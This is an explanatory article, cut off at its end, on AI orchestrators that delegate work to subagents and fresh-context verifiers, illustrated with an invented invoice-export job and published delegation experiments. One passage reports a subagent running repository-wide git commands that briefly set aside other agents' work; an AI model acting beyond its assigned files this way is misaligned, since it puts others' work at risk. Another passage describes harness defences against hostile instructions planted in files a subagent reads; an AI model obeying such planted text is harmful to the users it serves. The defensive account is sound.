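# Delegating subtasks to AI subagents and checking their work with fresh-context verifiers

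## What orchestrators, subagents and verifiers are

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, reading what they return, until it judges its task done. One of those tools can start another agent, which is an ordinary feature of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI's Codex. The orchestrator is the agent that holds the overall goal, hands out pieces of the work and combines the results. A subagent is an agent that the orchestrator starts for one piece of the work. The orchestrator can also start a verifier, an agent that only checks what the others made.

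### The model, its context and its harness

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Anthropic's Claude models, a token is about 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. A model's context is all the text available to it when it produces its next output. The model can use only this text and what it learned in training. The context window is the maximum size of the context. The software developer Simon Willison writes in *Subagents* that the limit is usually around 1,000,000 tokens, roughly the length of *War and Peace*, and that benchmarks frequently show better results below 200,000.

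An agent can fill that space with the output of the programs it runs. The model cannot run a program itself. It writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call, and the software around it runs the program and adds the output to the context. In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model first requests a test run, which shows three failures. It then reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again, and this time they pass. Its last output is a sentence reporting the fix, and the loop ends because that output contains no tool call.

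The harness is the software that does all this. It runs the loop, supplies the tools, prompts the user for permission when an action needs it, and starts other agents. Anthropic calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it. The harness can affect results considerably. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by LangChain, a company that makes software for agents, in which task completion on the benchmark Terminal Bench 2.0 rose from 52.8% to 66.5% when the harness configuration changed but the model stayed the same.

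Each pass through the loop makes the context longer, adding test logs, irrelevant files and reasoning that the model has since dropped. When the window is nearly full, many harnesses replace the history with a summary, which is called compaction. Zhu and colleagues point out that a poor summary can silently omit a constraint that the user stated early on, and that the agent will then base later work on the incomplete summary. Subagents are one way to keep most of this material out of the orchestrator's window.

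### An example job

An invented job will serve as the example from here on. A small company has a billing program and wants it to export invoices as files. Its developer gives an orchestrator a specification, which is the written statement of what the finished work must do:

1. A user can export one invoice, or every invoice in a chosen date range.
2. The user can choose between PDF and CSV, a plain-text table format that spreadsheets open.
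3. Both formats get their data through one shared interface.
4. Totals in both formats equal the totals in the billing program.
5. Every amount carries its currency.
6. Accented and non-Latin letters in customer names come out intact.
7. The export leaves out draft invoices.
8. Cancelled invoices appear, with a clear mark.
9. An export of 10,000 invoices finishes within two minutes.
10. The documentation explains each option to a bookkeeper who does not program.

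The orchestrator splits the job into five subtasks: the shared interface (the code through which both writers get their invoice data), the PDF writer, the CSV writer, the documentation, and the integration tests, which run the whole export from start to finish. The two writers are nearly independent of each other, but neither can get far until someone has settled the interface, and the integration tests have nothing to run until both writers exist. The requirements also don't match the subtasks one to one. Requirement 4 concerns the interface and both writers, so a subagent that has only one of those pieces cannot establish that the job meets it.

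Besides a list, a specification can be a detailed test suite or a function in another codebase for the model to port, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*.

### One delegation, step by step

Suppose that the shared interface exists and the orchestrator is ready to hand over the CSV writer. It does so with a tool call, much as it would to read a file. In Claude Code the tool has the name Agent, and the call contains a string of text, which is the brief. That string is the only content the orchestrator passes down, so Anthropic tells developers to put any file paths, error messages and decisions the subagent needs directly into it. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a university lecture, sets out four fields for a brief: the objective, the output, the tools and the boundaries, with a rule for when to stop. A brief for the CSV writer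 might run like this:

> Write the CSV exporter in export/csv_writer, taking all invoice data from the shared interface in export/interface. Requirements 3 to 9 of SPEC.md apply. You may read the whole project and run its tests. Change nothing outside your own file. Stop when the tests pass or after 30 minutes. Report what you built, which tests you ran and what is unfinished.

Next the harness opens a new context for the subagent. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a typical subagent in Claude Code starts with its own system prompt (standing instructions that come before everything else), the brief, the project's instruction files, and a snapshot of the code repository. It doesn't receive the orchestrator's conversation with the user or the files the orchestrator has already read. Some subagents start with less. Explore, a built-in subagent for searching code, skips the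 project's instruction files and the snapshot to keep research fast and cheap.

The subagent now runs its own loop, and the orchestrator can usually keep working in the meantime. According to OpenAI's *Multi-agent* documentation, a subagent may still be working after the action that created it shows as completed. Our CSV subagent might read thirty files, try a library that garbles accented names, discard it, write its own code and run the tests four times. All of this accumulates in the subagent's context, not the orchestrator's.

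When the subagent produces an output with no tool call, the harness places this final message in the orchestrator's context as the report. Claude Code first scans the text for passages that imitate the harness's messages, because the subagent may have read a web page or file containing hostile instructions. It also uses a header above the report to tell the orchestrator that instructions or claims of approval inside it carry no authority from the user.

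The orchestrator can open the new CSV writer and read its code directly. In OpenAI's system, the orchestrator and its subagents share one filesystem, and a Claude Code subagent starts in the same working directory as the main conversation unless the developer gives it a separate copy of the repository. But the orchestrator doesn't see what the report leaves out, such as the discarded library or a guess the subagent made about how the program marks a draft. Claude Code keeps subagents' transcripts on disk for 30 days by default, so a person can check them later.

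Information also gets lost when the orchestrator briefs a subagent. Suppose the developer told the orchestrator earlier that the accountant's spreadsheet needs semicolons between columns instead of the commas most CSV files use. None of the ten requirements covers this. Unless the orchestrator copies the remark into the brief, the CSV subagent won't receive it, and can produce a file that passes every test but opens incorrectly on the accountant's machine.

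Willison published a real example of delegation in which this happened harmlessly. Claude Code was asked to change a page that compares two versions of a text, so that a darker colour would highlight the changed characters within each line. It first sent an Explore subagent to find the relevant code. The brief listed four things to look for (templates, Python code, JavaScript and styles), the directories to search and some likely keywords. It didn't mention darker colours or changed characters, so the subagent searched without having been told why the code was needed. A few seconds later, the subagent reported the function's name and its exact lines in the file. Willison writes that the full report had all the details the orchestrator needed to start editing.

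A subagent can also be an orchestrator. By default, Claude Code allows three layers of subagents below the main conversation, with up to 20 running at once. Anthropic gives the example of a reviewer that starts a separate verifier for each problem it finds.

### Fresh, forked and long-lived contexts

The CSV subagent above had a fresh context: it started without the conversation, reasoning or tool results of the agent that called it.

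A forked subagent starts with a copy of the orchestrator's whole conversation. In Claude Code it also has the same system prompt, tools and model. A fork that took on the CSV writer would have the remark about semicolons, along with hours of discussion unrelated to CSV files. A fork's own tool calls still stay out of the orchestrator's context, and only its final result returns. Because a fork's context begins with the same text as the orchestrator's, the provider can reuse computation it has already done on that text (prompt caching), which lowers the cost. Anthropic says that a fork costs less than a fresh subagent when the task needs the same context. Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design* describes the same arrangement in Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent.

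A long-lived subagent keeps its context from one subtask to the next. If the developer asks for an extra column after the CSV writer is done, the orchestrator can go back to the subagent that wrote it, which still has its earlier tool calls, results and reasoning. In Claude Code, the orchestrator does this by sending a message to the finished subagent. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide for its GPT-5.6 models describes an action called followup_task, which assigns more work to an existing subagent. Anthropic's model guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends long-lived subagents to save time and money.

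"Fresh" and "forked" describe how a context begins, while "long-lived" describes what happens to it after the first report, so a subagent can start fresh and become long-lived. This matters when the orchestrator goes back to the CSV subagent to check whether the CSV writer meets the specification, because the subagent's context is already full of its reasons for writing the code that way.

### Workers and verifiers

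A worker produces something, such as code, documentation or search results. A verifier's only task is to judge whether work meets the specification. Both are subagents with a brief, but they differ in what the brief asks for and usually in which tools they get. Codex has a built-in worker role for implementation and fixes, and OpenAI's *Subagents* includes an example of a reviewer that runs in read-only mode. Anthropic's example of a code reviewer lacks the tools for editing and writing files, but "read-only" describes it more loosely because it keeps the command line, which can also change files unless another rule prevents it.

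Both of those reviewers check general concerns such as security, missing tests and readability. Those checks are useful, but code can pass them all and still include draft invoices in the export. A verifier for the invoice job would get the ten requirements and the finished work, with instructions to return a verdict and evidence for each requirement. When a verdict is partly a matter of taste, as with the tenth requirement, Anthropic suggests giving verifiers a rubric, a written description of good work of that kind.

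The alternative is self-review, in which the agent that did the work checks it in the same context. UT Austin's lecture compares the two. For self-review, the user asks the builder to review the change it just made and say whether it missed anything. For fresh-context review, a command saves the change to a file, and a new session reads the file and returns only actionable findings. The main reason people give for preferring the new session is that it has no earlier choices of its own to defend. A fork of the builder would not be a fresh-context verifier, whatever its instructions, because it inherits the builder's whole history.

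Ordinary software can run some checks without a language model. These mechanical checks include test suites, type checkers (which look for mismatched kinds of data in a program) and proof checkers. A test can compare the totals for requirement 4 and time the export for requirement 9, but it cannot determine whether a bookkeeper will understand the documentation. Anthropic advises users to give an agent a check it can run, because otherwise "the only thing deciding the agent is finished is the agent itself".

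People who build with these tools disagree about whether to split a job like the invoice export among several agents or give it to one. They also disagree about whether the result should be checked by a verifier with a fresh context, the agent that did the work, or tests and proof checkers.

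## The case for handing independent subtasks to subagents

The usual first argument for splitting a job among agents is speed, since independent subtasks can run at the same time. Each subagent also has its own context window, so a team can take in more material than would fit in any single window. Because a subagent sends back only a report, the orchestrator keeps most of its window free for decisions about the whole job.

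An early example is Claude's Research feature, which answers questions by searching the web. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context, because the system truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens. It then starts subagents, each of which explores one part of the question in its own context window and returns its findings. The lead agent combines them and decides whether to send out more searches. Finally, it passes everything to a separate agent that adds the citations.

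Anthropic's first agents searched for one thing at a time. Later, the lead agent started three to five subagents in parallel, and each subagent made three or more tool calls at once. These changes cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%, though Anthropic's article omits the underlying scores. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided the work among subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly from one company to the next and failed.

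In Anthropic's data, a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many. Anthropic also found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. So some of the 90.2% gain probably came from using more tokens, regardless of how many agents used them. Anthropic itself writes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. The argument for splitting the work is that one agent can't always make good use of that many tokens, because its context window fills up.

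### Keeping detail out of the orchestrator's context

Rahul Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax* (2026) that speed is the lesser benefit of delegating to subagents. The essay grew out of one session with Claude Code in which four subagents were reworking parts of a codebase. Their results were arriving out of order, and the session had become harder to follow than the code. Garg stopped the work and asked the orchestrator to criticise its own decision to delegate.

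Three subagents had finished after roughly 12, 7 and 5.5 minutes, so running them in parallel had taken about 12 minutes instead of 25. But while they were running, the orchestrator had suggested checking on them, and Garg had agreed. The tool it used returned a subagent's entire transcript, tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning and program output, when a line or two would have been enough. A second check did the same. The orchestrator judged that these checks had used more tokens than all the reading that the four subagents had duplicated. Garg had no token counts for individual calls and treats that comparison as the orchestrator's account, not as a measurement.

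Garg argues that the user pays for a token once, but a transcript that enters the orchestrator's context stays there for every later turn. It takes up space and makes it harder for the model to pick out what matters, even when plenty of space remains. A bigger window solves only the space problem. On this view, subagents are useful because they absorb repeated file reads, failed attempts and noisy reasoning that the orchestrator doesn't need. Garg calls this a belief and says that the session measured only the opposite case, in which the isolation failed.

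*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) describes a team of agents that wrote a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem concerns matrix-product states, which describe chains of quantum particles. The logs contain 219 orchestrator calls at about $40 each and 967 proof-writing calls at about $8 each. Orchestration accounted for 43% of the $20,206 total. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference in price to the large context that each orchestrator call carried. This supports Garg's point that an orchestrator with a full context is expensive, though it doesn't show that the full context led to worse decisions.

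The same project shows why some jobs need more than one context window. The finished library runs to about 227,000 lines of Lean, and the agents also had to work from several research papers and a proof plan that grew to 150 pages. No model could hold all of this at once, so Lu and colleagues split the work into many limited sessions and kept the lasting knowledge in files.

### Finding out which subtasks are independent

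All of this assumes that the subtasks can proceed separately. Coordination gets much harder when agents depend on one another, as researchers on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team point out in an account of agent teams building a text-based fantasy game. So the orchestrator needs to know which subtasks are independent before delegating them.

To find out, it can list everything that each subtask reads and everything that it writes. Two subtasks can safely run at the same time if neither one writes anything that the other reads or writes. If R(A) is the set of things that subtask A reads and W(A) the set that it writes, then A and B are independent when all three of these overlaps are empty:

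W(A) ∩ R(B) = ∅, R(A) ∩ W(B) = ∅, W(A) ∩ W(B) = ∅

If subtask B reads something that subtask A writes, A has to finish first. If both write the same file, they should run one after the other, or one subagent should do both. These rules follow from Bernstein's conditions, which come from early work on parallel computing.

For the invoice export, the list might look like this:

| Subtask | Reads | Writes | Minutes |
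|---|---|---|---|
| Shared interface | Specification, billing program | Interface code | 10 |
| PDF writer | Specification, interface | PDF code and its tests | 30 |
| CSV writer | Specification, interface | CSV code and its tests | 20 |
| Documentation | Specification, interface | User guide | 15 |
| Integration tests | Specification, interface, both writers | Tests of the whole export | 20 |

Each case in which one subtask reads what another writes becomes an arrow in a task graph:

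```
interface (10) --> PDF writer (30) ---> integration tests (20)
interface (10) --> CSV writer (20) ---> integration tests (20)
interface (10) --> documentation (15)
```

A subtask is ready to start when every subtask with an arrow into it has finished. At first, only the interface is ready. After 10 minutes, the orchestrator can launch the two writers and the documentation at the same time. The PDF writer finishes last, at minute 40, and the integration tests then run until minute 60. One agent doing everything in sequence would need 95 minutes.

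The longest path through the graph takes 10 + 30 + 20 = 60 minutes, and adding subagents can't shorten it. Writing the CSV code faster wouldn't help either. Two subagents are enough to finish in 60 minutes. One writes the PDF code and then the integration tests, while the other writes the CSV code and then the documentation, finishing at minute 45. The only way to go below 60 minutes is to speed up or split a subtask on the longest path.

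Briefing takes time too, and the order of the briefs affects how long the job takes. Suppose the orchestrator builds the interface itself and then spends three minutes on each brief. If it writes the PDF brief first, the PDF subagent starts at minute 13 and the whole job takes 63 minutes, because the orchestrator can write the other briefs while that subagent works. If it writes the PDF brief after the other two, the job takes 69 minutes.

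A list of source files can miss things that subtasks share. Two subagents may use the same test database, or both may change the file that lists the project's libraries. In Garg's session, one subagent ran git commands that set aside all uncommitted changes in the repository and then restored them, while other subagents were still writing there. Nothing broke, but the subagent's write set briefly included the other subagents' files.

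Two subtasks can pass the test and still require both subagents to understand the same material. Two of Garg's subagents worked on different files in the same part of the program, and each had to learn the same architecture and testing conventions before it could begin. Garg recommends grouping tasks by the knowledge they require, and calls this cognitive locality. In the invoice job, the interface keeps the duplicated reading small. Without it, both subagents would have to learn how the billing program stores invoices, and it might be better to give both subtasks to one subagent.

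After the session Garg added four rules to the orchestrator's standing instructions:

1. Launch two to four subagents at a time, and before launching five or more, consider merging tasks that share files or conventions.
2. Don't fetch a full transcript to answer a simple question about status.
3. Keep git commands that affect the whole repository out of the briefs of subagents that run side by side.
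4. When two tasks need the same files, combine them.

Garg tuned these numbers to one kind of work with Claude Sonnet 5 and doesn't present them as general. Lu and colleagues' orchestrator adopted a similar routine without being told to. It sent out three to five subagents at once, each with its own set of files to edit, then merged their work and built the whole project to check that the changes fitted together. Keeping the file sets separate was a convention, which no software enforced.

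### What goes into a brief

The lead agent in Anthropic's Research feature initially caused problems by sending subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that every subagent needs a brief stating its objective, output, tools and boundaries, the same four fields that UT Austin's lecture lists.

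A brief for the PDF writer, written to that standard, could read:

> Objective: Write the PDF exporter for invoices. Bookkeepers will send these files to customers and keep them for tax inspections, so correct totals and names matter more than layout.
>
> Requirements: Meet requirements 3 to 9 in SPEC.md.
>
> Context: The interface is finished. It gives amounts in whole cents with a currency code, and marks drafts and cancelled invoices in the field "status". The developer has ruled out PDF libraries that need a paid licence. The program's usual font lacks Greek and Cyrillic letters.
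>
> Files: Read SPEC.md, export/interface and notes/fonts.md. Edit only export/pdf_writer and tests/pdf. Another agent is writing export/csv_writer at the same time.
>
> Tools: Use the shell, the file editor and the test runner. Read the coding guide in skills/coding.md first. Run no git command that affects the whole repository.
>
> Boundaries: Don't change the interface. If it lacks something you need, stop and report what is missing.
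>
> Stopping point: Stop when your tests for requirements 3 to 9 pass, or after 45 minutes.
>
> Report: In at most 200 words, say what you built, which test covers each requirement, what you had to guess and what is unfinished.

The second sentence of the objective gives a reason. Anthropic advises giving reasons to Claude Fable 5, which tends to do better when it knows the intent behind a request. If the ten requirements don't settle whether to favor a prettier page or a safer total, a subagent that knows about the tax inspections has some basis for choosing.

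The line about the coding guide comes from something Garg discovered later. Garg had loaded skills, which are files of guidance for a particular kind of work, into the orchestrator's session and assumed that its subagents would follow them. They didn't, because subagents don't inherit skills. Garg considered having the orchestrator ask for approval before launching each subagent, but decided against it because the orchestrator had only lacked one fact, and a person would soon approve such requests without reading them. The orchestrator now names the relevant skill file in each brief.

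The brief above says nothing about which model the subagent runs on, because the orchestrator normally sets that in the tool call. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, treat the model as one of the four parts of every delegation. They write an agent as

Φ = (I, C, T, M)

where I is the instruction, including what counts as success, C the context, T the set of tools and M the model. The first two determine what the subagent knows, and the other two what it can do. Their orchestrator builds a new combination for each subtask instead of choosing from a fixed list of roles. It has only two actions, to delegate or to finish with an answer, so it can't open a web page or run a command itself. Everything it learns about the work comes from the subagents' reports, which typically contain a short summary, any files produced, and the errors if something failed.

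Ruan and colleagues compared AOrchestra with several other agent systems, all using Gemini 3 Flash. On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and other tools, AOrchestra answered 80.0% correctly in one run, against 66.1% for the best of the others. It scored 52.9% against 34.3% on 70 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 82% against 64% on 100 real software bugs from SWE-Bench Verified. But when the subagents ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, AOrchestra fixed 76% of the bugs, while mini-SWE-agent, a very simple coding agent, fixed 84% with the same model. AOrchestra also cost more, averaging $0.79 per GAIA question, compared with $0.07 for a plain single agent that also used Gemini 3 Flash and got 49.1% right.

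Capable subagents can't make up for an orchestrator that delegates poorly. When Ruan and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and left Gemini 3 Flash in the subagents, the GAIA score fell from 80.0% to 57.0%. Training the small model on 2,000 examples of delegation raised the score to 68.5%, so part of the skill can be taught.

They also tested how much context to pass on, using 50 GAIA questions and three versions of C. Subagents received only the instruction in the first version, everything the orchestrator had in the second, and context the orchestrator selected as relevant in the third. The scores for each difficulty level work out to 42 correct answers with no context, 42 with full context and 46 with selected context. (Two of the printed averages, 86% with no context and 96% with selected context, are higher than those scores imply.) A difference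 of four questions out of 50 is small, but it is in the expected direction.

In one of Ruan and colleagues' examples, the orchestrator makes such a selection. The question was how many figures in a museum's set of twelve zodiac animals have a visible hand. On the first attempt, the orchestrator guessed the catalogue numbers, and the subagent reported that they belonged to unrelated works. The orchestrator told the next subagent not to use those numbers. The fifth subagent ran out of time, but it had noticed that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves, and the orchestrator included this in the sixth subagent's context. The orchestrator reached the right answer, eleven, after ten attempts that cost about $3 in total. Later subagents started without the earlier failed searches in their context but still benefited from what earlier subagents had found.

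Lu and colleagues passed on such findings in files. Their orchestrator could attach notes to a brief as read-only background, such as a style guide or a list of statements already known to be false, with a counterexample for each. In their most common arrangement, a cheap model first searched Lean's mathematical library for useful results and wrote a memo with their exact statements. If the route looked feasible, the orchestrator attached the memo to a brief for an expensive model, which wrote the proof. This saved the expensive model from repeating the search and the orchestrator from keeping the memo in its own conversation. By the end, the project had about 450 files of notes.

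An error in the instructions can affect much of a project like this. Early on, the agents added to the theorem an assumption that holds in only a small class of cases. Lean accepted their proofs because they were correct for the narrower statement, and many later results came to depend on it. The physicists found the problem when they reviewed the plan, and the agents had to reorganise much of the earlier work. Each proof-writing subagent was poorly placed to notice the error because it worked only from the instructions, notes and files it received.

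A subagent that writes a brief for another subagent should also keep some of the work for itself. Otherwise each subagent can pass its whole task to the next, and none of them does the work. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes a rule against this in the coding agent Volt. When a subagent wants to start another one, it must state which part of the work it is handing off and which part it will keep. If it can't name anything to keep, the harness rejects the call and tells it to do the work itself. Our PDF subagent might hand off the search for a font that covers every customer's name and keep the layout, the totals and the tests.

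The rule doesn't apply to the top-level orchestrator, to read-only subagents that can't start others, or to an agent that splits its work into parallel pieces. Ehrlich and Blackman observed no runaway delegation in their evaluation, but they didn't test the rule separately. Their claim that it structurally guarantees delegation will end seems too strong, because a subagent could keep only a trivial part of its task each time, or split the task in two and keep nothing. A limit on depth, like Claude Code's three layers, is cruder but certain to end delegation.

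Early versions of Anthropic's lead agent were bad at deciding how much work to delegate. Some started 50 subagents for a simple question. Anthropic wrote rules of thumb into the prompt: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for finding a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents only for complex research with clearly divided responsibilities.

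### Asynchronous and long-lived subagents

In 2025, the lead agent in Anthropic's Research feature started a set of subagents and waited for all of them to finish. This kept coordination simple, but Anthropic described it as a bottleneck because one slow search could hold up the whole system and the lead agent couldn't steer the subagents while they ran. Anthropic expected asynchronous work, in which the lead agent continues while subagents run, to be faster. It also expected this to make it harder to combine results, keep shared information consistent and stop errors from spreading between subagents.

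By June 2026, Anthropic was recommending that Claude Fable 5 work asynchronously with subagents. The suggested prompt begins, "Delegate independent subtasks to subagents and keep working while they run." Anthropic says Fable 5 is much more dependable than Claude Opus 4.8 at running parallel subagents and staying in communication with them, but gives no figures.

In the invoice job, the CSV subagent reports at minute 30 and the PDF subagent at minute 40. An orchestrator that waits for both leaves the CSV report unread for ten minutes. An asynchronous orchestrator can read the CSV code immediately. If it finds that the interface rounds amounts wrongly, it can tell the PDF subagent before that subagent finishes building on the mistake. The orchestrator should learn that a subagent has finished from a short message. If it repeatedly fetches transcripts to check, it will have the same problem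 as Garg's orchestrator.

The invoice job also shows why the guide recommends long-lived subagents. If the CSV subagent goes on to write the documentation, it doesn't have to reread the specification and the interface, and prompt caching makes its existing context cheaper to process. It can also start at minute 30, as soon as it is free, without waiting for the slowest subagent to finish. Anthropic gives these reasons, again without measurements.

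Garg, by contrast, describes subagents as disposable. Both disposable and long-lived subagents keep their clutter out of the orchestrator's context, but the clutter builds up in a long-lived one. When the CSV subagent starts on the documentation, its context still contains a discarded library and four test runs that have nothing to do with explaining the export to a bookkeeper. Reusing a subagent makes most sense when the next subtask needs much of what the subagent has already read, which is Garg's idea of cognitive locality.

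### Fermat's Last Theorem with dozens of agents, then a thousand

The largest published examples of this way of working come from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is larger than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete version that a computer can check, which dozens of Claude agents wrote in Lean in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and includes about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents produced about six billion output tokens.

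Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) adds that they duplicated one another's work. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a Columbia platform built around a shared graph of mathematical statements. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and other agents could query the graph for unproved pieces that were ready. The graph resembles the task graph in the invoice job, but it is far larger, and the agents kept adding to it as they worked.

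Mathematics in Lean suits parallel work unusually well. An agent that uses a lemma needs to know exactly what the lemma states, but it doesn't need the proof, so it can prove a theorem from the lemma while another agent is still proving the lemma. Prove2Me kept statements and proofs in separate files to make this practical. However, a statement may turn out to be false after other agents have built on it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. Humans wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally commented on priorities.

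*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports a second run at Anthropic, with one lead agent and 999 helpers. Anthropic wanted to see whether a team could produce the proof without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing it. The run took 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as the first. Its proof was one-seventh as long.

The team started with a list of 60 statements, each with a one-line description, covering the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way to it. It also had the definitions these statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 lemmas the first team had already proved. The prompt contained instructions for the lead to divide the problem and assign the parts, and for the helpers to expect work from the lead and ask it about unclear tasks. Beyond that, the agents had to organise themselves. The harness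 also sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, each with some encouragement to keep going.

Each agent had its own virtual machine, because a single shared machine had reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the runs at that size had run out of memory, disk space or processing power, and Anthropic had to stop or restart them. With a thousand separate machines, the agents needed somewhere to exchange information, so Anthropic gave them a shared Postgres database, which they used to claim tasks, leave notes for one another and record finished work. An ordinary database works well for this because if two agents try to claim the same lemma at once, it can accept one claim and reject the other. An agent could also look up what others had done without loading their transcripts into its context.

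The helpers submitted their proofs through Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes. Each helper wrote a proof on its own branch, checked it with Lean's tools, and submitted it to the team's main branch, where a grader checked it. The lead therefore didn't have to read a thousand agents' proofs or rely on their claims that they had finished. Anthropic ran the agents in isolated sandboxes without internet access and monitored their actions.

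The second run was about nine times faster than the first, but that figure doesn't measure the effect of using a thousand agents instead of a few dozen, because the second team had a different model, a list of milestones, and definitions and lemmas that the first team had spent part of its 11 days working out. The two runs show that agents can divide a very large job among themselves and finish it, provided they can see which pieces are open and have a reliable way to check each piece. The agents in the failed attempts before Prove2Me worked on the same theorem but lacked a dependable record of who had done what.

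## The case for keeping the work in one agent

The main argument for giving the whole job to one agent is that subagents working side by side can't see each other's decisions. A subagent that writes part of a program makes many small decisions that its brief doesn't cover. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem could work separately because each piece had an exact statement in Lean, but most software has nothing so precise.

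Walden Yan co-founded Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. His *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025) uses the example of copying the mobile game Flappy Bird. One subagent is asked to build the background and another the bird. The first misunderstands and builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the one in the game. The orchestrator then has to combine the two mistakes. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), which summarises a session with Yan, compares this to a game of telephone.

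Copying the user's request into both briefs doesn't fully solve the problem. By the time the orchestrator splits the job, it has usually had a long conversation and read many files, and any detail in them could affect how a subagent should interpret its subtask. So Yan's first principle is to share full traces, the whole record of what an agent read and did. But two subagents working at the same time from the same record still can't see each other's work, so the bird and the background may have different visual styles. Yan's second principle is therefore that "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results." Yan advises developers to rule out, by default, any design that breaks either principle.

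### Two correct files that disagree

The same thing can happen in the invoice job. Suppose the developer wants every date-range export to end with one total in euros, and the orchestrator adds this requirement and the exchange rate to both briefs. The range contains three invoices for $10.00 each, and a dollar is worth €0.9137. The PDF subagent converts each invoice separately, rounds it to €9.14 and adds the results to get €27.42. The CSV subagent adds the dollars first, converts $30.00 to €27.411 and rounds that to €27.41.

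Both subagents have followed their briefs. Requirement 4 doesn't expose the difference, because the billing program has no euro total to compare with. The subtasks also meet Bernstein's conditions, since neither subagent writes anything that the other reads or writes, but those conditions cover files and other shared resources, not decisions. A single agent that had just written the PDF code would have the rounding rule in context when it started on the CSV code, though it could still fail to round the same way.

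Putting the euro total in the shared interface, where one piece of code would calculate it for both formats, would fix this case. But the orchestrator would have to identify rounding as a decision before it wrote the briefs, and a long job contains many such decisions. Willison recommends parallel subagents for editing files that don't depend on each other, because this can save significant time, but as the euro total shows, it can be hard to tell whether two files are independent.

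Yan's alternative is a single agent that takes one action at a time in one continuous context. For jobs that outgrow the context window, Yan suggests using a second model to compress the history into key details, events and decisions. Cognition fine-tuned a small model for this, and Yan says it is hard to get right. The need for compression is a weak point in the argument. A single agent avoids conflicts between simultaneous writers, but on a long enough job it also has to work from a summary that may leave something out.

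Separate contexts can also be an advantage. Anthropic says they reduce path dependency in research, which means one agent's early findings have less influence on where the others look. Yan accepts that subagents are useful for well-defined questions, because their searches stay out of the main agent's history. Conflicting decisions do less harm in this kind of work because the orchestrator can compare findings before any agent builds on them.

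The 2025 essay contains no measurements, but it describes a real case in which work went better when one model did all of it. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often misread descriptions that were slightly ambiguous. By 2025, tools more often had one model decide on the edit and make it.

### What Cognition changed its mind about

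Ten months later, Cognition was itself using several agents on one job. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) explains that models had become better at using tools, judging their own context limits and summarising their work for others. Customers were also running so many agents that managing and reviewing them had become a bottleneck.

One of Cognition's new arrangements pairs Devin with a separate review agent. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin proposes, and Cognition classes about 58% of those bugs as severe. The arrangement works best when the two agents share no context beforehand, which departs from the first principle of 2025, to share everything. Devin's wider context still matters after the review, when it has to decide which findings fit the user's instructions.

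Another option is for a small, fast model to do the work and call a more capable one, which Yan calls a "smart friend", when it gets stuck. Yan still favours sharing context here, and recommends giving the stronger model a fork of the whole conversation and a broad question such as "what should I do?" Cognition's SWE-1.5 was too weak for this to work well, because it didn't reliably call the stronger model at the right times or send it the right questions. Yan reports better results when Claude and GPT called each other, but gives no figures.

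Cognition also lets a manager Devin divide a large task, such as a change affecting a dozen services, among child Devins. At first, managers gave overly detailed instructions despite having limited context about the code. They also wrote instructions as if the children had information that only the manager had. Children didn't pass on discoveries that affected other children's work. Yan says each problem took dedicated work to fix, and that Cognition is still working on all of them.

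Yan's view of groups of agents writing in parallel hasn't changed. Yan calls unstructured swarms, in which agents negotiate freely with one another, "mostly a distraction". Yan now says multi-agent systems work best when "writes stay single-threaded" and the extra agents contribute "intelligence rather than actions". The manager arrangement doesn't fit this rule neatly, because child Devins write code too. It better fits a looser rule in which each piece of code has one writer and the manager makes the decisions that affect several pieces. Under that rule, the invoice job could still have separate PDF and CSV subagents, provided the orchestrator decided how to handle rounding first.

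Yan also discounts several demonstrations in which many agents built a web browser or a C compiler, because those projects had a simple test of success that software could check. Most software also depends on human taste and judgement. The Fermat proof had such a test too, so its success is weak evidence of how a thousand agents would handle a vague product request.

### One agent with skills

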